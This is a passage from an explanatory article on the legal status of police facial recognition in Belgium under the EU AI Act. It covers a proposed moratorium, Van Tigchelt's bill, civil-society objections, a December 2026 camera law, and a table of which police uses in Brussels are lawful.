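They also quoted at length the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks bans on facial recognition are the wrong way to fight surveillance. Schneier argues that a ban achieves nothing if the same organisations switch to tracking people by their phones. He wants rules on every kind of identification and on the trade in personal data. His argument is awkward to use for a ban, but it fits a three-year moratorium better, since legislators could use that time to write those wider rules.

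The proposal's outcome is unclear, and no record of a vote on it has come to light. In May 2022, Reclaim Your Face still described a Belgian moratorium as under discussion. If the proposal was still pending at the federal election of June 2024, it would normally have lapsed then. As a resolution, it could not have bound the police even if the Chamber had adopted it. A moratorium that began in the summer of 2020 would also have expired a few months after Protect My Face began.

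Van Tigchelt, a Flemish liberal, signed his bill on 11 December 2024. It would add an article to the Code of Criminal Procedure allowing live identification for every purpose the AI Act permits and for every Annex II offence that meets the four-year threshold. The bill could have covered only missing children and terrorist attacks, for example.

The public prosecutor would have to authorise each use in writing and state the purpose, the officer in charge, the places or events concerned, and the name of the person sought or the best available description. The authorisation could last up to three months. The prosecutor could extend it at any time by giving reasons, and Van Tigchelt's bill sets no limit on the number of extensions. The bill otherwise largely repeats the Act's conditions, including the impact assessment and the 24-hour rule for emergencies.

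The choice of the prosecutor as the approving authority might not survive a legal challenge. In its 2021 *Prokuratuur* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that Estonian prosecutors were not independent enough to approve police access to phone traffic and location data, because they direct investigations and later bring the charges. That case concerned a different EU law, and the AI Act accepts approval by a "judicial authority", which may well include Belgian prosecutors, but an investigating judge would still be a safer choice.

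The bill also does not specify which photographs the police could load into the system. According to the Act's preamble, the reference database should be appropriate to each use, and a prosecutor might insist on a single photograph of the person sought. But the choice of database seems too important to leave to individual authorisations.

The bill's current status is also unclear, with no known record of a committee debate or vote. Van Tigchelt's party, since renamed Anders, is now in opposition, which probably makes the bill harder to pass. The governing parties could still introduce a bill of their own.

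### The case for police use and the objections

Van Tigchelt's argument is mostly legal. He presents the Act as a balance between fundamental rights and the needs of criminal investigations, and says his bill follows its wording as closely as possible. He also suggests that police interests had already lost influence in the EU negotiations. The Council of the EU assigned the Act to its telecommunications working group and brought in justice and home affairs officials only later, while privacy advocates in the European Parliament pressed for limits. He considers the resulting text fairly restrictive.

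He called for urgent legislation before February 2025, citing the heavy fines for breaking the Act. This argument is weak because Belgium could comply without a new law if its police did not use the technology. He acknowledges in his own summary of the Act's preamble that countries can choose to allow no exceptions.

The bill's explanatory notes describe no Belgian investigation in which live matching would have helped. The hypothetical child abduction is a stronger argument for it. Police would be looking for one man in a few stations for perhaps a few hours, and the software could immediately discard every other face. For most people, that would be a small intrusion for a chance of saving a child. Officers already watch station cameras for wanted people, and they too miss some and stop the wrong ones.

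Police cannot install a facial recognition system in the hour after an abduction. They would have to buy the software, connect the cameras and train officers beforehand, and the system would remain in place between emergencies. Van Brakel notes that authorities in Belgium have already repurposed surveillance technology without clear oversight. She also warns that hackers could give foreign regimes control of such systems.

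LDH and the Liga voor Mensenrechten responded to the Act and Van Tigchelt's bill together in January 2025. The Brussels Times reported that they called the exceptions "very vague" and said they could apply to anything from illegal dumping to membership of targeted groups. Serious cases of dumping could qualify if the maximum sentence is high enough, because Annex II includes environmental crime. "Very vague" fits the rest of the Act's list less well, since much of it consists of named serious offences. The leagues would have had a stronger objection to the bill's use of the whole list.

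They also feared "population tracking" and closer surveillance of groups the authorities already treat as suspect, and asked people to consider what an authoritarian government might do with these powers. Such a government could repeal a ban with a majority in the Chamber, but the ban could keep the equipment from already being in place when that government took office.

The leagues wanted a parliamentary debate with experts and civil society, followed by a ban. A ban limited to live police use would change little at present, because the AI Act already prohibits it and Belgium has apparently made no exception. It would mainly make a political commitment explicit. A ban that also covered retrospective searches would change much more.

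Van Brakel also complained about the lack of debate. She doubts that governments will do more with the Act's safeguards than tick boxes on an abstract list of rights. She also raises automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. This is a problem for the rule against decisions based on software alone, because an officer who glances at two photographs and accepts the computer's match has arguably complied with the rule.

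According to Van Brakel, police often intervene even when a misidentification is obvious, and in the United States this has led to wrongful arrests. She also cites Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian man whom London police shot dead in 2005 after officers mistook him for a terrorist without using facial recognition. The case shows how dangerous a false identification can be in a terrorist investigation, but it does not show that software would make such errors more common.

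### The December 2026 camera law

On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a bill by Bernard Quintin, the interior minister, that makes it easier for police to watch surveillance cameras live. According to Aktualności.BE's *Policja z łatwiejszym dostępem do obrazu z kamer na żywo* (2026), they may do so when they need the images to intervene immediately, whether to keep public order or to investigate crime. They may also rewind the footage. The governing coalition voted for the bill. The Socialist PS, the radical-left PTB and the greens of Ecolo-Groen voted against, while Anders and the far-right Vlaams Belang abstained.

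The law seems to have begun as a preliminary draft that ministers approved in February. FOD Kanselarij van de Eerste Minister's *Wijziging van diverse bepalingen inzake de politiediensten* (2026) summarises that draft, which ranged from police recruitment to the visibility of police cameras. The government sent it to the COC, the Council of State and the prosecutors-general for their opinions. Neither the summary nor the reports of the vote by Aktualności.BE and in Haberler's *Belçika'da polisin kamera yetkisini genişleten tasarı Parlamentoda kabul edildi* (2026) mention facial recognition. The Haberler report also describes access to live images and past recordings.

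These accounts are short, so the law itself may contain a clause on facial recognition that they do not mention. But a general power to watch cameras could not satisfy the AI Act's exception, because Article 5 requires detailed national rules on permission, supervision and qualifying offences. The condition about immediate intervention is also a poor fit for live matching, because software that looks for wanted people has to scan everyone continuously, before officers have any reason to intervene.

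Belgian law already covered live viewing. A 2018 police camera bill in the records of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives extended the rules on visible police cameras to officers watching other organisations' cameras in real time. The number of cameras police can access has changed more. The 2025 railway agreement covers about 8,000 cameras in and around stations across Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *Police given full access to SNCB footage near stations*. It excludes around 7,000 cameras in train carriages, although Quintin's office said this could change. The Brussels Times reported that police also expect live images from Infrabel, which manages the rail network.

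Wider access to camera feeds matters to the campaign even if the new law doesn't mention facial recognition, because a later law could let police run face-matching software on those feeds.

### What police in Brussels may do today

The same rules apply to the six local police zones and to federal officers working in the Region. The position in early December 2026 appears to be as follows.

| Police use | Lawful? | Reason |
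|---|---|---|
| Matching faces live on street, metro or station cameras | No | Article 5 prohibits it, and no Belgian law allowing an exception is known |
| Searching recorded footage for a face with matching software | Probably not | The AI Act does not ban it, but Belgian law seems to provide no clear legal basis |
| Searching Clearview or a similar application | No | The COC has warned that any further use would be unlawful |
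| Using facial recognition on someone in front of an officer who will not give a name | Doubtful | Article 5 does not prevent it, but police still need a basis in other law |
| Comparing a traveller's face with their own passport at a border check | Yes, under border rules | This is verification |
| Watching live CCTV without facial recognition | Yes, within limits | The policing act allows it, and the new law will widen access once it is in force |
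| Reading number plates automatically | Yes, within limits | Federal law specifically provides for it |

Retrospective searches are the hardest to judge. The COC's findings concerned a foreign company's application and an airport trial. Police who searched Brussels footage against their own photographs, on a prosecutor's instructions, could argue that their case was different. The COC's reasoning about vague legal provisions suggests that they would be wrong, but the COC is only a supervisory body, and a court could disagree.

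Belgian courts generally exclude illegally obtained evidence only if the law expressly makes it void, the breach makes it unreliable, or its use would make the trial unfair. The COC might therefore reprimand a detective for using unauthorised facial recognition software to find a suspect, but the evidence could still help convict that person.
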